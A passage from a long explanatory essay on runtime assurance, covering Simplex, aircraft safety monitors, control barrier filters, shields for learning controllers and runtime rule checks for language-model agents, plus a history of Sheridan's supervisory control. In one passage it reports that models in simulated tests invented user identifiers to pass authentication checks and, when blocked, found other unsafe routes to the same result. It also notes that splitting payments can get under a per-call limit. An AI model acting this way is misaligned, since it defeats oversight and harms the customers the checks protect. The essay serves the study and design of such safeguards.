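Two of the draft's examples use a person as a backup. In one, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic recovery function, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. In the other, a safety pilot takes over from an experimental adaptive controller. Sheridan's human supervisor thus serves as a backup within runtime assurance, with the weaknesses that the experiments on missed failures revealed. A third example, from the German Aerospace Center, needs no person to intervene. If an unmanned cargo aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight to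 protect people in populated areas, even if the aircraft is lost.

### Who checks the monitor?

Certification specialists object that if safety no longer depends on the complex function, it depends on the monitor, which then needs the proof that the complex function lacked. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that a second monitor would only need a third to check it.

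F3269 requires the monitor, switch and recovery function to each meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If the consequences of an autopilot failure call for the strictest level, the autopilot's monitor must meet that level.

The usual reply is Sha's argument that a simple component is easier to verify. Engineers can also verify the monitor, switch and backup separately, then use assume-guarantee contracts to show that they work together. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration funded a comparison in which Peterson, DeVore and colleagues applied both runtime assurance and the established process to a design for an electric aircraft (*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, 2020).

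The reply is convincing for Auto GCAS, which has one danger and one manoeuvre, but it becomes weaker as the number of dangers grows. With n separate boundaries, an aircraft could be about to cross two or more at once in 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations, and the monitor needs a sound response for each. Three boundaries, such as the ground, other aircraft and a no-fly zone, give four combinations, while six boundaries give 57.

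NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. This keeps the monitors simple, but the architecture may steer an aircraft away from a mountain and into forbidden airspace. A system that considers all the dangers together can find a better escape, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. It also gives up some of the simplicity that the reply depends on.

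Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, because the extra parts would add cost, new ways to fail and new openings for an attacker. They quote the view that writing the specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. For example, a ground-collision monitor can pass every check and still fail to account for a radio mast that is missing from its map.

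## 2014–2026: safety filters, learned controllers and AI agents

Simplex and Auto GCAS protect a plant by taking all control away from the primary controller. In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada proposed a less drastic method for adaptive cruise control, in which a filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. Researchers have since put filters and switches around controllers that learn from data. By 2025 they were also writing runtime rules for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. People who use these agents do much of what Sheridan's supervisor did.

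### The smallest safe correction

To decide how far to correct a command, a safety filter needs a number, h, that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The plant stays safe as long as h never falls below zero, so the filter limits how fast h can fall:

h′ ≥ −α(h)

Here h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, that is zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set but not at all at the edge. If there is always an available command that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function.

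In each control cycle, the filter picks the command u that minimises (u − u_req)² while satisfying the condition, where u_req is the command the primary controller requested. For many plants this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

Hobbs and colleagues compare switches and filters on a vehicle that accelerates towards a wall. Its position is x₁, with the wall at 0, and its speed is x₂. The command u is its acceleration, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The vehicle starts at rest at x₁ = −1.75, and the primary controller always asks for full acceleration. While the vehicle is approaching the wall,

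h = −2x₁ − x₂²

This is the stopping rule for the car in the first section, v² ≤ 2ad, with a maximum deceleration of 1.

An ideal switch triggers only when h reaches zero. Under full acceleration from rest, x₂² = 2(x₁ + 1.75), so h = −4x₁ − 3.5. h reaches zero at x₁ = −0.875, halfway to the wall, where the speed is 1.32. Full braking from there stops the vehicle exactly at the wall.

For the filter, differentiating h gives h′ = −2x₂(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

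u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1

The filter passes full acceleration for as long as h is at least 4x₂. It first acts at x₁ = −1.53, when the speed is 0.66, by slightly reducing the acceleration. It allows no acceleration at all by about x₁ = −1.17, and then brakes gently. A steeper α lets the vehicle go faster for longer:

| | Ideal switch | Filter with α(h) = h | Filter with α(h) = 5h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at first intervention | −0.875 | −1.53 | −1.10 |
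| Speed at first intervention | 1.32 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Highest speed | 1.32 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Hardest braking | 1 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

The vehicle with the gentler filter, α(h) = h, takes longer to approach the wall. It is still about 0.23 away when the switched vehicle stops there after 2.65 seconds. But it can tolerate weaker brakes. If the maximum deceleration is 0.8 instead of 1, the switched vehicle hits the wall at a speed of 0.59, and the vehicle with α(h) = 5h also hits it. The vehicle with α(h) = h never needs more than 0.45, so the weaker brakes don't affect it. A designer could also give the switched vehicle a safety margin by making it brake earlier.

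The distance to the wall would not work as h, because its rate of change depends only on the speed, which a command cannot change instantly. The condition would then contain no u for the filter to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of this method. If engineers can find one and express it as h, the filter, unlike Simplex, needs no separate backup controller. For complicated plants, the filter can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does, and limit the command so that the manoeuvre remains possible.

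When a filter enforces several limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation finds no solution. They also warn that filters are more complex than switches and generally need more computing power.

### Shields for controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A car learning this way might have to drive off many cliffs before it learned to avoid them, which is acceptable only in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed protecting the learner with a "shield" during and after training.

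"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" describes two places to put a shield. It can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses. In both cases the learner can still optimize its rewards within the safety rules.

Engineers compute the shield beforehand by solving a game between the system and its environment. They assume the environment makes the worst possible moves, and the system wins if it never breaks a rule. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in states from which it can still win. Ramadge and Wonham's procedure similarly ruled out states from which an uncontrollable event could make the factory's shelf overflow.

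Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. The tank must not overflow, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for three seconds. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and people might draw none out during that time, so opening the valve could add up to 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres, even though the tank would not overflow for another few seconds.

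Designers can compute the shield without knowing how much water people usually take or how the learner makes its decisions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the work of computing it depends on the safety rules and a rough model of the environment, not on parts of the plant that don't affect safety. But the rough model has to cover the worst case. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres could add 9 litres, and the tank would overflow even if the shield worked as designed.

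Engineers can instead build the rules into the controller itself. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that they then have to rebuild it whenever the rules or the environment change. With a shield, they can leave the controller as it is.

### SOTER: switching in both directions

Many robots combine unverified components, such as a route planner from one supplier and a learned flight controller from another. In *SOTER* (2019), Desai, Ghosh and colleagues presented a programming language and runtime system that puts each unverified component inside a Simplex-style module. The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a safe controller and a safety rule, and the compiler generates the code that switches between the controllers.

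That code checks the plant at a regular interval, Δ. If any possible command could take the plant out of the safe region within 2Δ, it switches to the safe controller. Many earlier systems specified only this switch. SOTER also returns control to the advanced controller once the plant is far enough inside the safe region, because otherwise most of the advanced controller's ability would go unused.

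Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrolled a model city. Separate modules protected its route planning, its flight between waypoints and its battery. The battery module lands the drone if using maximum power for the next 2Δ could leave too little charge to land. If landing takes 10 per cent of a full charge and the drone can use at most 1 per cent in 2Δ, the module takes over when the charge falls below 11 per cent. The advanced controller gets control back only when the charge is above 85 per cent.

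On one tour, the advanced controller took 10 seconds by itself but sometimes hit obstacles. The safe controller took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between them, the tour took 14 seconds, so protection added 4 seconds instead of 14.

In a longer test, the drone flew for 104 simulated hours, with the advanced controllers in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. Desai and colleagues counted 109 times when a safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure, and 34 crashes, or about one every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time.

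Sha's group dealt with this problem in 1995 by giving the safety unit priority on the processor. Desai and colleagues used an ordinary operating system and believed that a real-time one would prevent the crashes, though they had not yet tested this. SOTER's proof assumes that each part runs on schedule. The simulated city was also easier to fly in than a real one, because the obstacles were fixed and known to the drone in advance, the position estimates were accurate and there was no wind.

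### Neural networks in aircraft

Aircraft software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers look for unintended functions by checking whether their tests have exercised every part of the program's structure. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that this method fails for neural networks because a few tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

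Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, makes aircraft equipment and has put runtime assurance around such networks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes one of the company's demonstrations, in which a network steered an aircraft on the ground. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline. The engineers deliberately trained it badly. For example, they trained it only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. Monitors predicted how far the aircraft would stray and commanded it to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

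Cofer asks whether a monitor and backup can be simpler to verify than the network. To check steering, the monitor needs the position of the centreline, which is also what the network estimates. The Collins engineers instead used satellite positioning, a conventional program that detects lines in images, and measurements of the aircraft's acceleration. The system relied on whichever estimate had the highest confidence. This makes the monitor independent of the network but no longer very simple.

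Collision avoidance suits a monitor better, because predicting two flight paths and measuring the gap between them is easier than planning a good escape. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network to steer an aircraft around another one and return to its route. Their simplified simulation set tighter limits than the real aircraft had, with turns of up to 3 degrees per second instead of 5, so the real aircraft would be able to follow the planned path.

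The network produced a list of 20 waypoints in less than 60 milliseconds. In 2021 the researchers demonstrated it on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State. The network succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most failures, the other aircraft had started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. Runtime assurance could not have prevented those failures, because the encounters began outside the safe set. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to work alone, and said it needed a safety layer.

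The Collins system compared the network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner, predicted whether each would keep the aircraft well clear, and selected one. Cofer's 2023 slides list tests with different encounter angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network, but give no success rates.

The engineers also used a program called Marabou to check mathematically how the network would behave. The network always turned away from an aircraft that was flying in the same direction and was less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not always turn away when an approaching aircraft had reached the minimum permitted distance. Such a fault is a good reason to have a monitor. The checks also show that engineers can sometimes prove useful facts about a small network.

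Someone still has to decide which limits the monitor should enforce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) used hazard analysis to identify these limits for a neural-network autopilot that flies in formation, with runtime assurance to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted area. An aircraft's limits are mostly distances and speeds, which engineers can measure, but the limits for an AI agent are often harder to state.

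### Rules for what an agent may do

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "refund this order" or "delete this file". Every call passes through ordinary code before it takes effect, and programmers can put a check there.

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment that exceeds a threshold, a rule can ask the user for confirmation or make the agent re-examine what it has done. The trigger and condition act as a safety monitor. The response takes the place of the backup controller, although it may only ask a person to approve the action, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

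Checking calls one at a time can miss a pattern across them. If a rule requires confirmation for payments above $1,000, an agent can make ten payments of $900 without confirmation. Enforcing a rule about the total or the order of events requires keeping track of earlier calls.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. A programmer could use it to require that an agent check a customer's identity before opening the account. Agent-C translates each rule into formal logic and restricts what the language model can generate so that the output complies. In tests on several benchmarks with models of different sizes, the agents followed the rules 100 per cent of the time and did no harm by the benchmarks' measures. They completed tasks at least as well as agents using existing safeguards, and the extra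 computation was modest.

These are the best possible figures, but they cover only the rules that someone supplied. Agent-C also used language models to write formal rules from policies in plain English. This makes the system much easier to use, but if the model misreads a policy, Agent-C will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

Runtime protection usually reduces performance somewhat, as when the drone took four extra seconds. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested whether it can also improve an agent's results. In its benchmark, the software accepts actions that the written policy forbids, and success depends on the final state of the records. For example, an agent can cancel a booking against the policy without getting an error message, and may then have no way to restore it. Fixed checks before each action prevent such violations, and in the experiment they could also raise the share of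 tasks completed correctly. The effect depends on the benchmark. It is smaller for agents that seldom make irreversible mistakes, and a badly written check can block the right action.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes runtime monitors as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety. Some can check a rule in milliseconds. But the survey warns that they guarantee safety only for the next step or few steps, and that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes the task safely. In tests on simulated customer service, language models made up user identifiers that got them past authentication checks. After a check blocked one unsafe action, they also found other unsafe ways to reach the same result.

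An invented identifier causes the same kind of problem as the faulty velocity sensor in the Simplex example. The check works correctly on false information, because that information comes from the component being checked. Looking the customer up in a separate database would help, if the check also confirms that the request comes from that customer.

### No agreed state, model or backup

The monitor for the vehicle approaching the wall needs only two numbers, but no such list exists for an agent that can read email, edit files and buy things. The agent's situation includes the contents of its files and accounts, what it has told people, and what other programs are doing at the same time. Engineers could reasonably disagree about which of these facts belong in the state.

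Runtime assurance also depends on a model that predicts what each command will do. The filter uses the equation for h′ to calculate how braking changes the vehicle's position relative to the edge of the safe set. No equation predicts how an email will affect its recipient. Without such a model, a check can test whether an action breaks a rule now, which is like testing whether a state is in the constraint set, but it can't compute whether the agent will still be able to avoid breaking one later.

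Suppose an agent has to upgrade a database. The rules allow it both to delete old backups to make space and to start the upgrade. It does both, the upgrade fails halfway, and there is no backup left to restore. The agent broke no rule, but like the car two feet from the wall, it was already in an unsafe state when it started the upgrade.

Finally, an agent often has no verified backup to switch to. Stopping it is simple, but stopping it partway through a database upgrade may leave the database in a worse state than either the old version or the new one. A recovery block can restore a program's own data, and an agent's files can often be restored in the same way, but a payment or a message to a customer is much harder to undo.

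Supporters of runtime enforcement have answers to each of these problems. Alshiekh and colleagues' argument for shields addresses the first, since it holds that a check needs information only about the part of the world that matters to its rule. Software that enforces a spending limit, for example, needs the amounts but not the agent's reasoning. This argument is convincing for payments and file permissions, but less so for a rule such as "do not mislead the customer", because the check would have to interpret the conversation about as well as the agent does.

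Rules about the order of actions can partly replace a model that predicts their effects. A programmer who foresees that an upgrade might fail can forbid the agent to start one without a recent backup. Agent-C can enforce that rule without predicting anything, but somebody has to think of the danger first. The vehicle's filter does not require anyone to foresee individual manoeuvres, because the equations cover all of them.

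Refusing a call is often a harmless backup. An aircraft has to keep flying while its computer decides what to do, but many office tasks can wait for a person. *AgentSpec* uses this by including user confirmation among its responses. This works less well for an agent that has to act within seconds, or for one that works overnight when nobody is there to confirm.

Rules for agents can therefore guarantee that certain actions never happen, which is useful when those actions are the main danger. They do not yet guarantee that a safe way to continue always exists, which is the stronger guarantee that the filter and the Simplex ellipse provide.

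### People supervising coding agents

Some researchers have returned to Sheridan's work to describe the people who use agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied how experienced programmers supervise agents that write software. Nineteen programmers each spent up to about 40 minutes on a task from their own work, using their usual agent and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised it. Park and colleagues used the results to revise Sheridan's five functions.

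| Sheridan's function | What the programmers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote down goals, limits and success criteria, often with an agent's help |
| Teach | Did this mostly as part of planning, and separately only to correct the agent |
| Monitor | Watched the agent work, left it to work while they did something else, and reviewed the finished result |
| Intervene | Gave the agent new instructions or fixed the code themselves |
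| Learn | Updated files of instructions and project knowledge for the agent to use next time |

Planning and teaching merged because an agent can act on a plan stated in ordinary language. SUPERMAN's operator had to decide to remove the nut and then show the arm each position, but one programmer in the new study said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Learning also changed, because these programmers stored some of what they had learned in files for the agent, whereas in Sheridan's account the supervisor's own understanding improves.

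The biggest difference is in monitoring. Park and colleagues added a separate stage for waiting because the programmers often stopped watching the agent. Some started another agent on a different task, and one sometimes watched YouTube. The programmers then checked the finished work by reading the code, running tests or trying out the program.

The experiments on missed failures suggest that people who divide their attention like this will overlook many errors while the agent is working. That may be acceptable for code, because a programmer can usually inspect and undo the changes before anyone uses them. It would be much riskier with an agent that makes payments.

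Park and colleagues then applied their framework to 102 Reddit discussion threads with almost 13,000 comments. They coded 30 of the threads first and found 366 passages about reviewing finished work but only 73 about monitoring an agent in progress. These counts reflect what people wrote about, which may differ from how they spent their time. Programmers said they reduced the work of supervision by putting more effort into the plan, saving repeated instructions in files, and giving part of the supervision to other agents. One programmer had one agent write a plan and another criticise it until the two agreed.

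An agent that reviews another agent is an automatic monitor, but it is just as hard to verify as the agent it reviews. Both may also misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way, just as separately written programs can contain the same error.

The study gives good evidence that Sheridan's framework is still useful for describing this work but needs changes. The evidence for the exact stages is weaker, because Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's five functions to participants before they drew their diagrams. Participants were told not to feel bound by the functions, but the explanation may still have influenced the diagrams. Park and colleagues did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes the programmers missed, so the study cannot show which way of supervising works best.

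### New levels of autonomy

The idea of levels has also returned in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and acts with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. An approver gives or refuses permission, and an observer can only monitor.

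Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A company could require users to approve each important step a very capable agent takes, or let a simple one run without approval. They also propose certificates stating an agent's level, to help govern what it may do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) presents a scheme companies can use to rate the risk of their own agents. It traces autonomy scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and the 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The framework adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

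Like the 1978 scale, the new one leaves out separate automatic checks, such as one between the agent and its tools. An agent that can spend any amount is at the same level as one that Agent-C restricts with strict rules if the users of both only observe.

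## How much of runtime assurance descends from Sheridan

People who write autonomy scales for AI agents still cite Sheridan, but writers on runtime assurance usually trace the idea to other work. The 2022 preprint of the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists 214 references, none of them by Sheridan. They describe the idea as "independently reinvented" in many areas. They do cite research on how people come to trust automation, which Sheridan had written about since the 1980s, so he may have influenced the field indirectly even if its engineers never read him.

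### The reference lists

The most useful documents for testing this are those in which engineers first explained Simplex and those through which the Air Force and ASTM adopted it. They include a 2015 report by Schierman and others, which Nagarajan and colleagues call the seminal work on runtime assurance for adaptive flight control. In the table, "open" marks a document whose references still need checking.

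| Document | References by Sheridan |
|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, 1995 | None among 7 |
| The 1996 revision of that report | Open |
| Seto and colleagues, 1998 | Open |
| Sha, 2001 | Open |
| Clark and colleagues, 2013 | None among the first 192 of at least 287 |
| Schierman and others, 2015 | Open |
| The ASTM standard F3269 | Open |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, on the standard's second edition | None among 16 |
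| Hobbs and colleagues, 2022 preprint | None among 214 |

That makes 429 entries without Sheridan, although some works appear in more than one list. The evidence is most limited for the 1990s, the decade for which it matters most, because only one of the early Simplex documents has a result.

Even that result means little. Sha wrote or co-wrote six of the seven works in the 1995 list, and the seventh is a handbook on real-time analysis. The list also omits Randell, although Sha's group had discussed recovery blocks in its 1993 report to the Navy, so the group could have left out Sheridan even if it knew his work. In the acknowledgements, which are slightly more informative, Sha and colleagues thank people for help with control, software engineering and examples from industry, but no one for advice on human operators.

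The Air Force study is better evidence. Clark and colleagues number their references in order of first citation. The first 192 are cited in the account of the concept's origin and the chapters on safe boundaries, monitoring and timing, and the rest are from a chapter on model-based design. In the introduction, Clark cites a newspaper article about Google's car and writes that its driver must be able to "monitor and intervene", two of Sheridan's five functions.

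### Other accounts of the origin

Nagarajan and colleagues begin their history with Seto and colleagues in 1998 and Sha in 2001. They credit Seto and colleagues with proposing the term "simplex architecture", but Sha's group had used the name by 1991. Engineers writing a short history of their own field can evidently miss seven years of one group's work, so they could easily miss a predecessor in another field.

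Clark credits Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin with the original concept and says that runtime assurance was identified as a key technology as early as 2002. But in a 2014 poster, Barron Associates wrote that the work "started with" the Simplex framework and named Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto of Carnegie Mellon. The poster is probably more reliable, because a company has little reason to give away credit for its own invention.

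The poster also shows that the Air Force's contractor knew Simplex and extended it, so "independently reinvented" does not describe the whole field. The phrase fits Auto GCAS better. Its designers based the timing of recoveries on tests with pilots, and the ASTM working group later included it in an appendix to the standard as an example of runtime assurance.

Other accounts cite both Lee and colleagues' 1999 paper and Sha's 2001 article. The 1999 paper is an early use of the term "runtime assurance", and Sha's article explains the backup controller that Lee's system lacked.

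In the abstract of the 2001 article, Sha calls his method "forward recovery", a term from research on fault-tolerant software. Forward recovery brings the system from its present state to an acceptable one, whereas a recovery block goes back to saved data. Sha's choice of term therefore places Simplex in Randell's field. In 1995, Sha and colleagues explained safety limits using the examples of a circuit breaker and anti-lock brakes, which are ordinary automatic protection.

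The descent of Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) from Sha's work is well documented. Sha chaired her committee, and her abstract opens with his 2001 article. She then says that she takes from it a way of combining two algorithms that keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The lists and origin accounts above contain no similar evidence connecting Simplex to Sheridan.

### The NASA project that used both ideas

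The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a NASA-funded project at Honeywell and SRI International. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) considered an aircraft in which software replaces one of the two pilots. They specified the software's autonomy as levels 8 and 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer does the whole job and may or may not report to the person. They also proposed an independent safety monitor.

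Their argument for the monitor starts with how hard the new software is to verify. It might learn from human pilots or plan its actions during the flight, so engineers may lack the detailed requirements they would normally verify it against. The monitor would instead compare the state of the whole aircraft with a simple model of safe flight. For example, software that raises the landing gear may need complicated rules about when to do so, but the monitor might only check that the gear is up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency. The monitor would also watch the human pilot's actions.

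Alves and colleagues limit the risk per hour with the formula

R ≤ c₁FP₁ + c₂P₂

Here F is the chance that the aircraft, including its pilot and software, gets into a dangerous condition, P₁ is the chance that the monitor misses it, and P₂ is the chance of a false alarm. The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm are c₁ and c₂. They suggest that P₁ should be at most 0.1, a figure they admit is a guess. If F were one in 100 million, the chance of an undetected danger would be at most one in a billion. They would allow about one false alarm per aircraft per year, which makes P₂ roughly one in 10,000.

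The first term multiplies failure rates, as Boyd's calculation for Canadian reactors does, and it also depends on the failures being independent. Alves and colleagues therefore want the monitor to be designed differently from the rest of the automation and physically separate from it. This reasoning comes from reliability engineering. Sheridan's scale helped them define the problem, but their argument for the monitor does not depend on it.

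The project also has a link to earlier work on runtime assurance through one of its members, John Rushby. Clark's study cites his 2008 paper on "runtime certification". The monitor could therefore plausibly have come from that work. It is also only part of a runtime assurance system, because it raises an alarm but leaves the response to the pilot or the software.

The project shows that engineers had combined Sheridan's levels with an independent monitor by 2018. Simplex was already more than 20 years old, so that combination cannot explain where Simplex came from.

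### Shared sponsors and shared words

The Office of Naval Research helped fund the 1995 Simplex report, and the Navy had also funded much of Sheridan's undersea research. NASA researchers attended his 1983 workshop. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), whose group included people from NASA, the Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration, discussed autopilots for small aircraft in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*.

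These connections are weak evidence because the same few bodies support so much American research on aircraft and control. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of descent from Sheridan starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90 per cent of groups that built on his work would share a sponsor with him, but so would 60 per cent of other groups. A shared sponsor then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the chance to about 14 per cent.

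Suppose that half of the groups that built on Sheridan's work would cite him when explaining their design, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. Such a citation would multiply the odds that a group built on his work by 50, raising the probability to about 85 per cent. Without the citation, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent. Different figures would change these results, but a citation that explains a design would still be much stronger evidence than a shared sponsor.

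A shared phrase can be just as misleading. "Supervisory control" appears in Clark's study in a passage about discrete-event systems, where it means the theory that Ramadge and Wonham founded. Someone who searched the study for the phrase might mistake this for a link to Sheridan.

The Barron Associates poster describes a person "on the loop" in a "supervisory/managerial role" over a group of unmanned aircraft, which is close to Sheridan's comparison with a manager and several workers. Schierman's team may have taken this description, directly or indirectly, from the human-factors tradition. But the description concerns the person's job, and the poster traces the monitors and backups to Simplex.

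### Comparing the designs function by function

If runtime assurance were an automated version of Sheridan's supervisor, it would perform most of the same functions. The table compares his human supervisor with the runtime assurance mechanism, which sits between the primary controller and the plant.

| Function | Sheridan's supervisor | Runtime assurance mechanism | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
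| Setting goals | Chooses subgoals and changes them as work proceeds | Enforces limits that engineers wrote beforehand | None |
| Teaching | Tells or shows the computer what to do | Gives the primary controller no instructions | None |
| Monitoring | Watches for faults, progress and mistaken goals | Checks whether the plant is about to become unsafe | Partial |
| Intervening | Gives new instructions, takes over or stops the job | Alters a command or switches to a backup | Partial |
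| Returning control | Hands the work back when satisfied | Hands it back under a fixed rule, if at all | Partial |
| Learning | Uses experience to plan better | Stays the same until engineers change it | None |

Sheridan's supervisor and a Simplex monitor differ in how they return control after a takeover. The supervisor can first find out what went wrong and give the computer better instructions, whereas the monitor returns control when the plant is far enough inside the safe set, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

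Sheridan gives the final say to the person, while designers of runtime assurance can give it to the person or the machine. Alves and colleagues argue that designers must settle this in advance. A system that protects an aircraft from a malicious pilot has to be able to overrule the pilot, so it cannot also let the pilot overrule it when it fails.

Runtime assurance has no counterpart to learning in Sheridan's framework because engineers trust the monitor and backup after verifying them, and a monitor that changed itself with experience could invalidate that verification. The primary controller can learn without this restriction. Sheridan's framework, in turn, has no counterpart to the calculation of a region from which a verified backup can recover the plant, which is central to Simplex.

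The remaining similarity between Sheridan's scheme and Simplex is mostly that something watches a controller and acts when it misbehaves. Fermi's pile had that in 1942, and so does any machine with a circuit breaker, so the similarity is weak evidence that Simplex descends from Sheridan. Historians who trace how manuscripts were copied look for shared peculiar mistakes, because two manuscripts with the same correct word may have different sources. The distinctive features of Sheridan's scheme are subgoals, teaching and the division of work between a local and a remote computer, and Simplex's safety mechanism uses none of them.

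Runtime assurance comes closest to Sheridan's supervisor when the backup is a person, such as the safety pilot in the draft ASTM standard. Nagarajan and colleagues call this arrangement a "prevailing paradigm" in flight tests of autonomous vehicles, so the background they give for it is test flying rather than research on supervisory control.

### Weighing the three explanations

Direct influence has the least support. Sha's group could have come across Sheridan's work, since he and Ferrell had presented it at an artificial intelligence conference in 1969, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

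Sheridan's influence through human-factors research is better supported, but the evidence concerns later work on how people use these systems. Hobbs and colleagues cite the studies of pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Those studies came out two and three years after the system entered service, so they cannot have shaped its original design. Sheridan's influence on them is also hard to isolate, because many other people had studied trust in automation by then.

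Research on inattentive operators could have mattered earlier, by persuading engineers to replace human monitors with automatic ones, but the flight engineers gave different reasons. Clark wanted to replace the human monitor because a car that needs one cannot drive by itself. The abstract of Schierman's talk *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* argues that systems with "no human oversight" need stringent certification. Both arguments rest on the absence of a supervisor, not on supervisors doing their job badly. Alves and colleagues do warn that pilots in a supervisory role may rely too much on automation and lose track of what it is doing, but they were writing in 2018.

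The monitor and backup were probably invented independently of Sheridan. Sha's group recorded how it got from the upgrade problem to analytic redundancy and the recovery region, and none of those steps required research on human operators. But Simplex did draw heavily on fault-tolerant computing, and the Air Force work drew heavily on Simplex.

This conclusion is limited because citations don't capture every influence. Engineers pick up ideas from lectures, colleagues and sponsors' meetings without citing them. An idea can also become so familiar that people stop naming its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". By the 1990s, the idea of a person supervising an automatic system may have been that familiar.

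The later reference lists are also less independent than they look. In his 2020 slides, Cofer cites the first ASTM standard and Clark's study. A reader would have to follow Clark's references to find Sha, and Sheridan would be a step further away even if Sha had relied on him. Sheridan's absence from recent lists is therefore weak evidence about his influence in the 1990s. Lists can also change between versions. Castrejon reports that the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues later appeared as a 38-page article in a control engineering magazine, and the count of 214 references applies only to the preprint.

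The reference lists still to be checked, from 1996, 1998 and 2001, could change the result. A passing mention of Sheridan would show only that the Simplex group knew of him. A citation in a paper's explanation of the monitor or the backup would be much stronger evidence of his influence, as would an interview in which Sha said he took either idea from supervisory control.
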